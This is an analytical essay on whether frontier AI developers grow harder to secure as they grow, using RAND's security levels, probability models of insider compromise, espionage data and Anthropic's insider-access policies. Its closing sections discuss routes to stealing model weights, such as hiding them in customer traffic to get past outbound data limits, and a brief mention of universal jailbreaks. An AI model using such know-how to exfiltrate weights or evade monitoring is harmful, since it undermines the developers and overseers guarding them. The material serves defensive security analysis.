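# Why large frontier AI developers may be harder to secure than small ones

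## What does it mean for security to get harder as an AI developer grows?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Like drug makers and chip designers, these companies own secrets that cost a great deal to produce and far less to copy. Criminals, rivals and foreign intelligence services have reasons to want those secrets. A developer's ability to guard them depends on money and skill. It may also depend on the developer's size, and there are serious arguments both that being larger helps and that it hurts.

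### What a thief would take

A developer's most valuable single asset is its set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, compares these costs. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting talent and infrastructure. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

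A developer also cannot supervise the use of stolen weights, as Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, said in a podcast interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The developer can watch for abuse when customers use a model through its own servers, but not when a thief runs a copy elsewhere, and the thief can retrain the copy until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Nevo worries most about that kind of misuse, so the release of a better model a few months after the theft does little to ease the concern.

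Developers also hold algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models. These are in code, documents and people's heads. A thief needs chips and engineers to use an insight, but can then apply it to every later model. An insight may also fit into a few sentences, whereas the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the risk of a leak generally rises with the number of employees and contractors who work with an insight.

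### RAND's attackers and levels

How secure a developer is depends on who is attacking it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The classes describe the effort behind one operation against one target.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
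| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
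| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

An insider is someone with legitimate access that could be misused, such as a senior researcher. Insiders are an odd fit in OC3 because they may have almost no budget or hacking skill, but RAND put them beside the crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The budgets for OC4 and OC5 also leave out the infrastructure a state has already paid for, its legal cover and its ability to intercept communications.

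The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker categories, OC1 to OC5. For example, a system at SL3 can likely stop OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. SL5 is described more tentatively, as a level at which one could "plausibly" claim that a system stops most OC5 operations.

A developer has to do different kinds of work as it moves to higher security levels. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary good practice everywhere, such as keeping the weights on servers and off laptops, guarding the data centre and having outsiders review the defences. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, stricter authorisation for sensitive actions and two independent layers of security. At SL4, the developer needs four layers, stops relying on software alone at critical points, builds limits into hardware and must have a security team that can discover previously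 unknown software flaws. SL5 requires eight layers, and all weights except those in production use must be stored on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that full SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

Developers do not publish their own level, so the public has only estimates. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some seemed much further behind. The mid-2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3 with some SL4 measures, including Anthropic's rule that only approved programs may run. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people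 familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to the summary by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

These estimates come from Thiergart's personal impression and a newspaper's unnamed sources, not a published audit. But they are consistent with each other, and they imply that the two companies are exposed to the state operations in OC4. Lack of capital is a poor explanation, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Either these companies have chosen not to pay for SL4, or something about them, possibly their size, makes SL4 hard to reach at any price they would accept.

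### The claim and the counterargument

The usual view is that size makes security easier. RAND notes that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level, and several of the expensive items are fixed costs, which don't depend on how much the company sells. A developer with ten customers needs a team that can find unknown flaws just as much as a developer with ten million does. It also needs the same elite outsiders to test its defences by attacking them, and much the same engineering to put special hardware between the weights and the network. A developer with large revenue can absorb these costs more easily than a newcomer can. High security would then be a barrier to entry, and a law that required SL4 of every developer would shield incumbents from competition as well as protect the weights.

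The counterargument is that growth changes the thing to be protected. Nevo gave the shortest version of it to Rodriguez and Harris. Suppose the head of a frontier developer lets 50 employees read the weights in full, and is 98% confident in each of them. Nevo doubts that any chief executive knows 50 such people, given that the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that outsiders can bribe, extort or persuade. But grant the 50. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is

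0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so a leak is more likely than not, at nearly two in three. With ten people on the same terms the chance of a leak would be about 18%.

The same arithmetic covers more than people. The attack surface of a company is the full set of points at which an attacker could get into its systems or reach its secrets. If there are *k* separate routes to the weights, and route *i* succeeds in a given year with probability *pᵢ* independently of the rest, the chance of at least one theft is

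P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Every new route makes P larger, and defending one route does nothing to protect another. RAND's experts say that heavy investment against malicious code does not make up for weak physical security or a bribed employee, and that one forgotten copy of the weights can undo an otherwise thorough defence. A growing developer adds routes as it hires researchers, signs contracts with suppliers, writes internal tools and adds exposure points, which are separate places or organisations where the weights are stored or run. Thiergart says that more complex systems generally have more attack surface, and that SL5 therefore requires radical simplification.

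Complexity can also grow faster than the number of systems. Ten internal systems have 45 possible pairwise connections, while 100 have 4,950. If a security team had to check every connection, growing from 10 systems to 100 would give it 110 times as many to check.

The supposedly fixed costs of security may therefore also depend on a developer's size. For SL4, RAND calls for reducing the attack surface until people can harden, review and test the remaining critical parts, often by hand. A compact developer starts close to that point, while a sprawling one first has to dismantle working arrangements, which RAND expects to reduce productivity and convenience as well as cost money. On this view, there is a minimum cost to reach SL4, but it is higher for a larger company. A small team with few systems and one well-guarded site might reach SL4 for a fraction of what an incumbent would pay.

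Much depends on whether the routes to a secret have to multiply as a developer grows. Nevo's 50 people have full permission to read the weights, and few jobs require that. RAND recommends software interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. A developer of several thousand people could in principle keep its insider pool, the set of insiders who can reach a given secret, down to a few dozen. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to roughly the low tens, while others replied that such a cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND commented that better interfaces would ease the conflict considerably.

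### Three measures of "harder"

"Harder to secure" can mean at least three things, and an argument can be right about one and wrong about another:

- the yearly chance that the company suffers a theft;
- the total cost of reaching a given security level;
- that same cost per unit of revenue, or of output such as the number of queries answered.

In a hypothetical example, a large developer and a small one run the same controls today. Under those controls, each person with access to the weights has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a theft, independently of the others. Both developers now want to reach SL4. This will cost the large developer more because it has more tools and sites to bring up to standard.

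| | Small developer | Large developer | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| People with access to the weights | 20 | 600 | 30 |
| Yearly chance of theft under today's controls | 2% | 45% | about 23 |
| Total cost of reaching SL4 | $60 million | $1.5 billion | 25 |
| Revenue | $200 million | $20 billion | 100 |
| Cost of SL4 as a share of revenue | 30% | 7.5% | 0.25 |

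The large developer is far more likely to lose its weights this year, and fixing the problem would cost it 25 times as much, but it can also afford the fix much more easily. Both sides of the dispute could cite this table as support.

A diseconomy of scale is a cost or risk that grows faster than the organisation does. The risk of theft is best measured in expected thefts per year, because a probability cannot exceed 100% however large the company gets. There is a diseconomy if doubling the staff more than doubles that number. In the example, expected thefts rise thirtyfold, from 0.02 to 0.6 a year, while staff grows twentyfold. This is a diseconomy, but only because access spread faster than hiring. If the large developer had given access to 400 people, the same one in five as the small developer, its expected thefts would have risen in proportion to its staff, though the chance of at least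 one theft in a year would still have been 33%. Nevo's multiplication therefore shows that a larger insider pool is more dangerous, but not that there is a diseconomy of scale. That requires something more, such as access that spreads faster than headcount, new hires who are riskier than existing staff, or systems whose connections multiply.

Total cost shows a diseconomy of scale if doubling the staff more than doubles the price of a given security level. That happens in the example, where the bill grows 25-fold while staff grows 20-fold. Cost per unit of revenue shows a diseconomy if the share of revenue spent on security rises as revenue rises. In the example that share falls from 30% to 7.5%, an ordinary economy of scale. The two results differ because revenue grows 100-fold, five times as much as staff. A business that sells software through its own servers can plausibly grow that way.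 If revenue had only kept pace with staff, the large developer would have earned $4 billion and spent 37.5% of it on reaching SL4, a larger share than the small developer's 30%.

The right measure depends on who is using it. A government that fears a stolen model should care about the yearly chance of theft and how much damage the model could do. Cost per unit of revenue is the natural measure for competition between two firms that both have customers. It is of little use for a newcomer that has no revenue yet and must pay for security with its investors' money. That company needs someone to put up the $60 million, and it benefits from its larger rival's $1.5 billion security bill only if the rival is actually made to spend the money.

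## How does the chance of a compromised insider grow with the number of people who have access?

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example in which each of 50 trusted employees had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, but the example did not specify a time period. Comparing developers of different sizes requires a yearly rate, so let p be the probability that a given person with access becomes compromised during a year. A compromised person is one willing to steal the secret or hand it over, whether for money, out of conviction or under threat.

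### From one person to a pool

If n people are independent of one another, they all stay honest for the year with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The earlier formula for separate routes to the weights then becomes, for the chance of at least one compromised insider,

P₁ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is small, P₁ is close to np, so doubling the number of people with access roughly doubles the risk. In larger pools, P₁ grows more slowly, because a second compromised insider doesn't change whether there is at least one. With an illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance is about 0.5% for 50 people, 4.9% for 500 and 26% for 3,000. As in Nevo's example, this growth alone is not a diseconomy of scale.

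The chance of a compromise grows with years of access just as it does with the number of people. A pool of 500 people has 2,500 person-years of access over five years, and at the same p the chance of at least one compromise is 22%. People who leave no longer count toward the total for model weights once the developer cuts off their access, but they still count for algorithmic insights because they remember them. If a fifth of the 500 leave each year and new staff replace them, 1,000 people know the insight by the end of the five years. The total is then about 3,750 person-years, and the chance is 31%.

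Espionage cases show that people can pass on secrets from memory. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. Of the 209, 62 held no security clearance when they began, and ten of those relied on their memory of classified information.

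The same cases suggest that n is larger than the number of authorised people. Another 21 of the 62 worked with an accomplice who had access, and five simply stole the material. One of the five, Randy Jeffries, was a messenger at a firm that transcribed testimony for congressional committees. He took home classified pages that he was supposed to destroy and offered them to the Soviet Military Office.

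### What the two-person rule changes

Under a two-person rule nobody can carry out a sensitive action, such as copying the weights, without a second person's approval. A thief then needs a partner. The chance that the pool contains at least two compromised people is

P₂ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

where the last term is the chance of exactly one. For small np this is close to (np)²/2.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | Reduction |
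|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.001% | about 400-fold |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.12% | about 40-fold |
| 3,000 | 26% | 3.7% | about 7-fold |

The two-person rule reduces risk for pools of any size, but it helps small pools far more. Going from 50 people to 500 multiplies the remaining risk by about 100, because the risk now depends on the number of possible pairs. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, while 3,000 people form about 4.5 million. This diseconomy of scale exists even if new staff are no more likely to be compromised than existing staff.

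However, P₂ is only the chance that two compromised people exist, and they may not be able to carry out a theft together. They may work for different governments or not know about each other. They also need to be able to approve each other's requests, which the developer controls. If the approver must come from the requester's own team of ten, 3,000 people form only 13,500 eligible pairs, and the chance that both members of at least one pair are compromised is about 0.01% instead of 3.7%. If software picks the approver at random from the whole pool and each thief tries once, the chance is about 0.003%. In both designs, the risk grows in proportion to n rather than n². The quadratic growth comes from letting people choose their own partners, and a large developer can avoid most of it with little effort.

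This arithmetic still treats the two people as independent, which is doubtful. In Herbig's data, 27 of the offenders who began in 1990 or later were recruited rather than volunteering, 11 of them (41%) by family or friends. In an earlier case, Marta Velazquez, a Cuban agent, befriended Ana Montes at graduate school in 1984 and recruited her. Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top intelligence official on the country.

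Suppose that a lone compromised insider has a 10% chance of getting a second approval by winning over a colleague. The chance of defeating the two-person rule becomes

P₂ + 0.1 × np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

which is about 0.05% for 50 people, 0.6% for 500 and 5.9% for 3,000. The small pool loses most of its special advantage: its risk rises about 40-fold, against less than twofold for the largest pool. The 10% is a guess, but any figure of that order means that the risk in a small pool comes almost entirely from personal ties and hardly at all from coincidence. Small teams whose members know each other well are where one would expect such ties, which counts against choosing approvers from the requester's own team.

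A careless approver has the same effect in the formula as a corrupt one, so if honest colleagues approve one request in ten without reading it, the figures are the same as above. Security scholars have debated a related problem in guarding nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards may reduce security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error (one fault defeats several safeguards together), social shirking (each guard leaves the work to the others) and overcompensation (people take more risks because they feel protected). Its computer simulation supported two of the three.

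Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show a need for careful planning but don't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. The same seems true of the two-person rule, which cuts the risk for 3,000 people from 26% to about 6% even with the 10% weakness. Sagan later said, in a panel discussion published as CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had made them realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

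### Shared grievances

A mass layoff or a bitter dispute over the company's ethics can affect the whole staff in the same year. According to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, a review that draws on PERSEREC's research, employees who think their employer has broken an unspoken bargain may work less hard, leave or, in extreme cases, turn against the organisation.

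For example, p could still average 1 in 10,000 but be 1 in 20,000 in nine years out of ten and 11 in 20,000 in the tenth. For 3,000 people, the average yearly chance of at least one compromise then falls from 26% to 21%, because the compromises bunch together in bad years. The chance of at least two rises from 3.7% to 5.8%. The two-person rule is therefore weakest in the bad years, when the developer most needs it.

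### Recruiters who choose their target

The basic formula treats betrayal as spontaneous and random. That fits volunteers, who made up 39 of the 66 offenders since 1990 whose route into espionage Herbig could establish. Foreign intelligence services recruited another 16. Recruiters look for employees with debts, a grudge or a relative abroad, rather than choosing at random.

Suppose that 1% of staff would accept a well-judged offer. An attacker who approaches one person at random has a 1% chance of success, however many people have access. An attacker who can tell exactly who would accept succeeds if there is at least one such person among the n people with access. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 18% for 20 people, 39% for 50 and over 99% for 500. Against this attacker, cutting access from 3,000 people to 500 barely reduces the risk, and the developer has to get down to a few dozen to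 reduce it much. This gives some support to the RAND experts who insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people.

Real recruiters are somewhere between these extremes. They can't be sure who will agree, and every failed approach risks a report to the security team. But the search has become easier. State actors increasingly use sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook to find and entice employees who know about valuable technology, according to the *Commandments* review. A state that cares enough to study a whole staff list gains more from a longer list.

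### Screening and monitoring

Screening and monitoring both lower the effective p. If screening lets through a share s of the people who would otherwise have become compromised, and monitoring stops a share d of the thefts they attempt, the chance of at least one successful theft is

1 − (1 − s(1 − d)p)ⁿ

For small risks, halving the effective p reduces the risk about as much as halving the number of people with access. If screening stops half of the potential compromises and monitoring stops half of the rest, the risk for 3,000 people falls from 26% to about 7%. That is still 14 times the risk for 50 people with no such controls. To match those 50, the larger developer would need to make its effective p 60 times lower. It does have more money to spend on this, and monitoring software costs less per person when it covers more people.

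Even a perfect check at hiring would miss spies who turn after joining, and most may have done so. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* names Montes as the only one of more than 200 convicted spies who appears to have entered government with bad intentions. Velazquez appears to be another, since Herbig's account says Cuba recruited her in 1983, before she worked for a series of government agencies from 1989. Screening is also difficult because spies are rare. If one person in 100,000 will become a spy, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest people produces about 1,000 false alarms for each spy it could catch.

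Screening may also get worse as the pool grows. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), Sagan noted that 5.1 million Americans had clearances in 2014, and argued that vetting often becomes less reliable when more people need them. In the formula, p would then rise with n. If p doubled with each tenfold increase in the pool, starting from 1 in 10,000 at 50 people, the chance of at least one compromise would be 9.5% for 500 people and 64% for 3,000. Expected compromises would grow about 200-fold while the pool grew 60-fold. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers can vet as fast as they hire, though the doubling is only an assumption and Sagan described the tendency without measuring it.

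There is some evidence on what monitoring by colleagues could catch. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department material without permission. In 32 cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Nearly a quarter of the 83 had told someone who was neither an accomplice nor a handler. If colleagues had reported all 32 people and the department had stopped them in time, d would be 39%, and the risk for 3,000 people would fall from 26% to 17%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because behaviour looks more suspicious after an arrest than before one.

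Herbig found that the authorities caught 28% of offenders since 1990 before they passed anything on. The true share is presumably lower, since her data exclude spies who haven't been caught. Late detection also helps an AI developer less than it helps a spy agency. An agency that stops a spy after a year still protects everything the spy would have taken later, but a thief needs to copy a set of weights only once.

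Developers have one advantage in that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and moving them over a network leaves traces that carrying out a bag of papers doesn't. By contrast, the *Commandments* review reports that 73% of offenders in the exfiltration study used no technology to get material out, and that the most common method was to hide it in a bag or clothing. Volume is not complete protection, though. Jaros and colleagues mention Harold Martin, a contractor accused of taking 50 terabytes of government data over two decades, on paper and in digital form.

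### Known spies among cleared Americans

So far p has been an assumption, but it can be estimated from data on Americans with security clearances, a well-documented population with access to secrets. In Herbig's data, 67 people began spying between 1990 and 2015, and 37 of them held a clearance at the time, or 1.4 a year. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, counts 4.24 million people eligible for access to classified information in October 2019. That works out to about one known case per 3 million people a year.

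The choice of denominator changes this rate only a little. Counting only the 2.95 million people who had access in 2019 gives one in 2 million a year. Using the 4.9 million people cleared in October 2012, from FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, gives one in 3.5 million. These results are rough because they use single-day counts for a 26-year period. The *Commandments* review gives 1 in 100,000, based on more than 200 spies among more than 20 million people cleared since the Second World War, but that covers each person's whole time with a clearance. If people held clearances for ten years on average, the yearly rate would be one in a million.

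If each person with access had a one in 3 million chance of being compromised each year, the number of people would hardly matter, since a developer could give 3,000 people access and face a 0.1% annual chance of a compromise.

The real rate must be higher, because Herbig counts only cases described in open sources, and she has no doubt that others remain secret or undiscovered. The public learned of Velazquez's case, for example, 30 years after Cuba recruited her. But raising the rate from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 10,000 would take about 300 hidden spies for every known one, which would be a remarkable failure of counterintelligence, though ten for every known one is easy to believe.

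A wider definition of spying gives a higher count. The Cato Institute (2021) identified 1,485 people who spied on American soil from 1990 to 2019, for states or for commercial ends. That is about 50 a year, but nobody knows how many people had access to the secrets they sought, so we can't use the figure to calculate the probability that a given person with access is a spy.

In Herbig's and ODNI's figures, people with top secret clearances account for 26 of the 37 cleared offenders but only a third of the cleared population. Their known rate of offending is about one in 1.4 million a year, roughly five times the rate for people with lower clearances. This difference is consistent with more valuable secrets attracting more attempts, but the numbers are small, and investigators may watch top secret staff more closely.

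### Grimes's estimates from exposed secrets

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, took a different approach. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret. His model assumes that one leak from any of N people, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret, and that leaks arrive independently at a steady average rate. The chance of exposure within t years is

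L = 1 − e^(−tφ), with φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes's rate φ is the same expression as P₁, which is a probability. Using it as a rate allows for overlapping leaks twice. For 3,000 people and a p of 1 in 10,000, his formula gives a 23% chance of a leak in a year instead of 26%, and it can't give more than 63% in a year for a pool of any size. The difference is negligible for small pools.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that came out, assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then, and solved the equation:

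- the US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance, with up to 30,000 people and six years, gives about 4.1 in a million;
- the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, with up to 6,700 people and 25 years, gives 4.2 in a million;
- the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, with up to 500 people and six years, gives 245 in a million.

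Grimes meant these estimates of p as lower bounds, so he chose high headcounts. For PRISM he used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 3,000 of them knew about the program, p would be ten times higher. But the estimates could still be too high, because a secret exposed after six years may have come out unusually early. If the chance of exposure by then was really 10%, the PRISM estimate would fall about sevenfold. Grimes concedes that using only exposed secrets may push p up, though he thinks his other choices outweigh this.

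Within days, Jonathan Jones, posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into an equation that holds only for a fixed number. As a result, some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time and noted that his main conclusions, which used constant numbers, still stood. He used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The corrected form is also the right one for a developer that is hiring, and when risks are small it amounts to adding up person-years.

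Another commenter, Martin Robbins, raised an objection that the correction doesn't address. He argued that a general p cannot be derived from three cases, one of which gave a value more than 50 times higher than the other two. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, answered that three estimates are better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Robbins's argument is stronger here, because a low p is the cautious choice when the aim is to show that huge conspiracies fail, but not when a developer wants to know how many people it can trust.

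The table below shows P₁ for each of these rates. The last column gives the largest pool that keeps the ten-year chance of a compromise at or below 5%.

| Where p comes from | p per year | 50 people | 500 people | 3,000 people | Largest pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cleared offenders | 1 in 3 million | 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.1% | about 15,000 |
| Grimes, PRISM | 1 in 240,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.2% | about 1,250 |
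| Illustration | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 26% | about 50 |
| Grimes, FBI forensics | 1 in 4,100 | 1.2% | 12% | 52% | about 20 |

A developer could give its whole staff access at the value of p in the first row, but only about 20 people at the value in the last. The curve has the same shape in every row, so making the pool ten times larger makes it up to ten times riskier whatever p is, but whether that increase matters depends on p.

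### Why these rates transfer poorly to AI companies

Most differences between cleared officials and AI researchers suggest that p is higher at an AI company. The government investigates cleared staff before giving them access, and those who spy face long prison sentences. The average cleared American knows nothing that a foreign state would spend much to learn, while someone who can copy a frontier model's weights has access to an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A recruiter also has only a few AI companies to study. The top secret figures suggest that this concentration of value matters, but they don't show how far to extrapolate.

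Awareness may be lower too. INSA, an association of US intelligence and national security organisations, observes that many private and academic institutions don't see themselves as targets and assume that everyone involved shares their commitment. Espionage statistics cover deliberate betrayal, but *Seven Science-Based Commandments* reports that careless employees cause more insider incidents than malicious employees do. A careless employee may let in someone who will steal the weights.

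Grimes's rates have a different problem, which is that they come from three scandals, each revealed by someone who thought the public had been wronged. An AI company's staff might speak out in the same way over a safety problem, but how often people do that is a poor guide to how often they would secretly sell weights. A leaked scandal also becomes public, whereas a buyer of stolen weights has every reason to keep quiet, so a developer could lose its weights without the theft ever appearing in the statistics.

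A developer can't determine p from its own record either. Suppose 500 people have had access for two years and no theft has come to light. If p were 0.3% a year, the chance of such a record would be about 5%, so the record is only weak evidence against lower values. Showing with the same confidence that p is under 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 person-years without a known theft, such as 3,000 people for ten years, and even then only if the company would have noticed every theft.

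Several developers together would accumulate person-years faster than one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that each company report how many people have each tier of access, how it vets them, and its records of security violations and insider risk. The reports would go to regulators in confidence, since a public account of insider defences could help a thief. The proposal goes beyond current industry practice, and any p for an AI company is a guess until some such reporting is in place.

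## How many people can reach a frontier model's weights?

The number of insiders who can reach a frontier model's weights is as uncertain as the rate at which insiders betray their employers. Frontier developers publish very little about this number, and total headcount is a poor substitute because few jobs require access. Even a published figure would mean little unless the company explained what it counted as access, since there are several ways to reach a set of weights.

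### Four kinds of access

The most direct kind of access is permission to read the weight files, which also allows a person to copy them. A larger group can log in to systems that process the weights, perhaps to run an experiment or fix a server that answers customers' queries. Whether these people can copy the weights depends on how well the system separates using a model from reading its weights.

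Some engineers can change those systems. They may not have permission to read the weights, but they could grant it to themselves or add code that sends the weights elsewhere. Data centre technicians have physical access to the machines. They may not have accounts on them, but with enough skill and time they might extract the weights from a running machine's memory.

The table below gives invented numbers for one large developer. Each person appears once, under the strongest access they have.

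| Kind of access | People | Chance that a compromised person gets a copy out | People × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to read the weights | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Access to systems that process them | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Power to change those systems | 150 | 40% | 60 |
| Physical access to the machines | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Total | 2,600 | | 160 |

This developer could truthfully say that 50 people can reach the weights, or that 2,600 can. Its risk of theft is about the same as if 160 people had access and any of them could get a copy out. In this example, halving the number of people with read access lowers that figure of 160 by only an eighth, while halving the chance that an engineer can slip in a harmful change lowers it by almost a fifth.

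### Anthropic's two classes of insider

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, including a security standard called ASL-3. The standard applied to models that could, for example, significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological weapon. It required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic.

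A footnote narrowed Anthropic's ASL-3 promise about employees. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as the risk from insiders who had neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. ASL-3 did not cover "sophisticated insider risk", which came from insiders who had persistent access to such systems or could request time-limited access. It also did not cover any insider whom a state had compromised.

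Until May 2025, the exclusion covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why Anthropic widened it. For weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards) than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft did not affect the risk much. This argument is reasonable for amateur weapon makers but much weaker for a rival state that wants the model itself, because the excluded employees are the ones such a state would most like to recruit.

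### The dispute over the number

In late 2025, users of the online forum LessWrong debated the size of this group. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies at the cloud companies that host its models, and probably could not provide it. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, replied that Anthropic's policy excluded this scenario, because people with authorised access count as insiders even if they work for a partner.

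Habryka answered that on this reading there were about 2,000 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the people he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. At the earlier illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the yearly chance of at least one compromised insider would be 18% to 26% with 2,000 to 3,000 insiders, compared with at most 1% with 50 to 100.

Karnofsky thought more of the insiders would be at Anthropic than outside it, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He did not give a total. He later wrote that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process the weights.

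Neither number is good evidence of the pool's real size. Habryka did not show how he arrived at 2,000 to 3,000, and the lower range was only what readers had assumed. The two men also used different definitions, since Karnofsky had in mind permission to read the weights, while Habryka was counting everyone with physical or digital access to the machines that process them. The exchange does show that the choice of definition can change the size of the pool by a factor of 20 or more, and that even someone at the company who was involved with the policy had read its definition differently from how it was written.

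Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, no longer defines basic and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that the whole industry meet a much stricter test once AI can automate AI research. Developers should then be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, would get little help from the models in causing a catastrophe. However, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. Its own plans include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems.

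### What developers say they have done

RAND's 2024 report advised developers to move all copies of their weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls, and to cut the number of people authorised to use them. The first step makes the second easier, because each copy comes with its own readers and administrators. If five copies have 30 different administrators each, 150 people can change a system that holds the weights. A researcher who copies the weights into a project folder for a quick test gives everyone on that project access until someone deletes the copy.

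Anthropic has described its limits on access in the most detail. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a two-person rule for access to the weights. In a longer report on the same measures, Anthropic says an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

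Expiry reduces the number of people who have access at any one moment. If 600 people are eligible and each needs access for two days in 30, only about 40 have it on a typical day. This protects well against an outsider who hijacks an employee's account, since the account will usually have no access, but less well against a compromised employee, who can wait until their work gives them a good reason to ask. For insider risk, the relevant number is closer to 600 than to 40. The 2025 policy reflected this by counting anyone who could request access as a sophisticated insider.

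Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which gives its security team a chance to notice a theft in progress. Two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

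A limit on outbound data could get weaker as a developer gains customers, because the model's answers have to leave the same systems that hold the weights. A developer that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, has to allow four megabytes a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as customer traffic and use all of that capacity would need about six days to copy two terabytes. With ten times the traffic, the thief would need about 14 hours. A large developer can avoid most of this problem by setting a separate limit for each group of machines, so that a thief who controls one group can't use the capacity allowed for the others.

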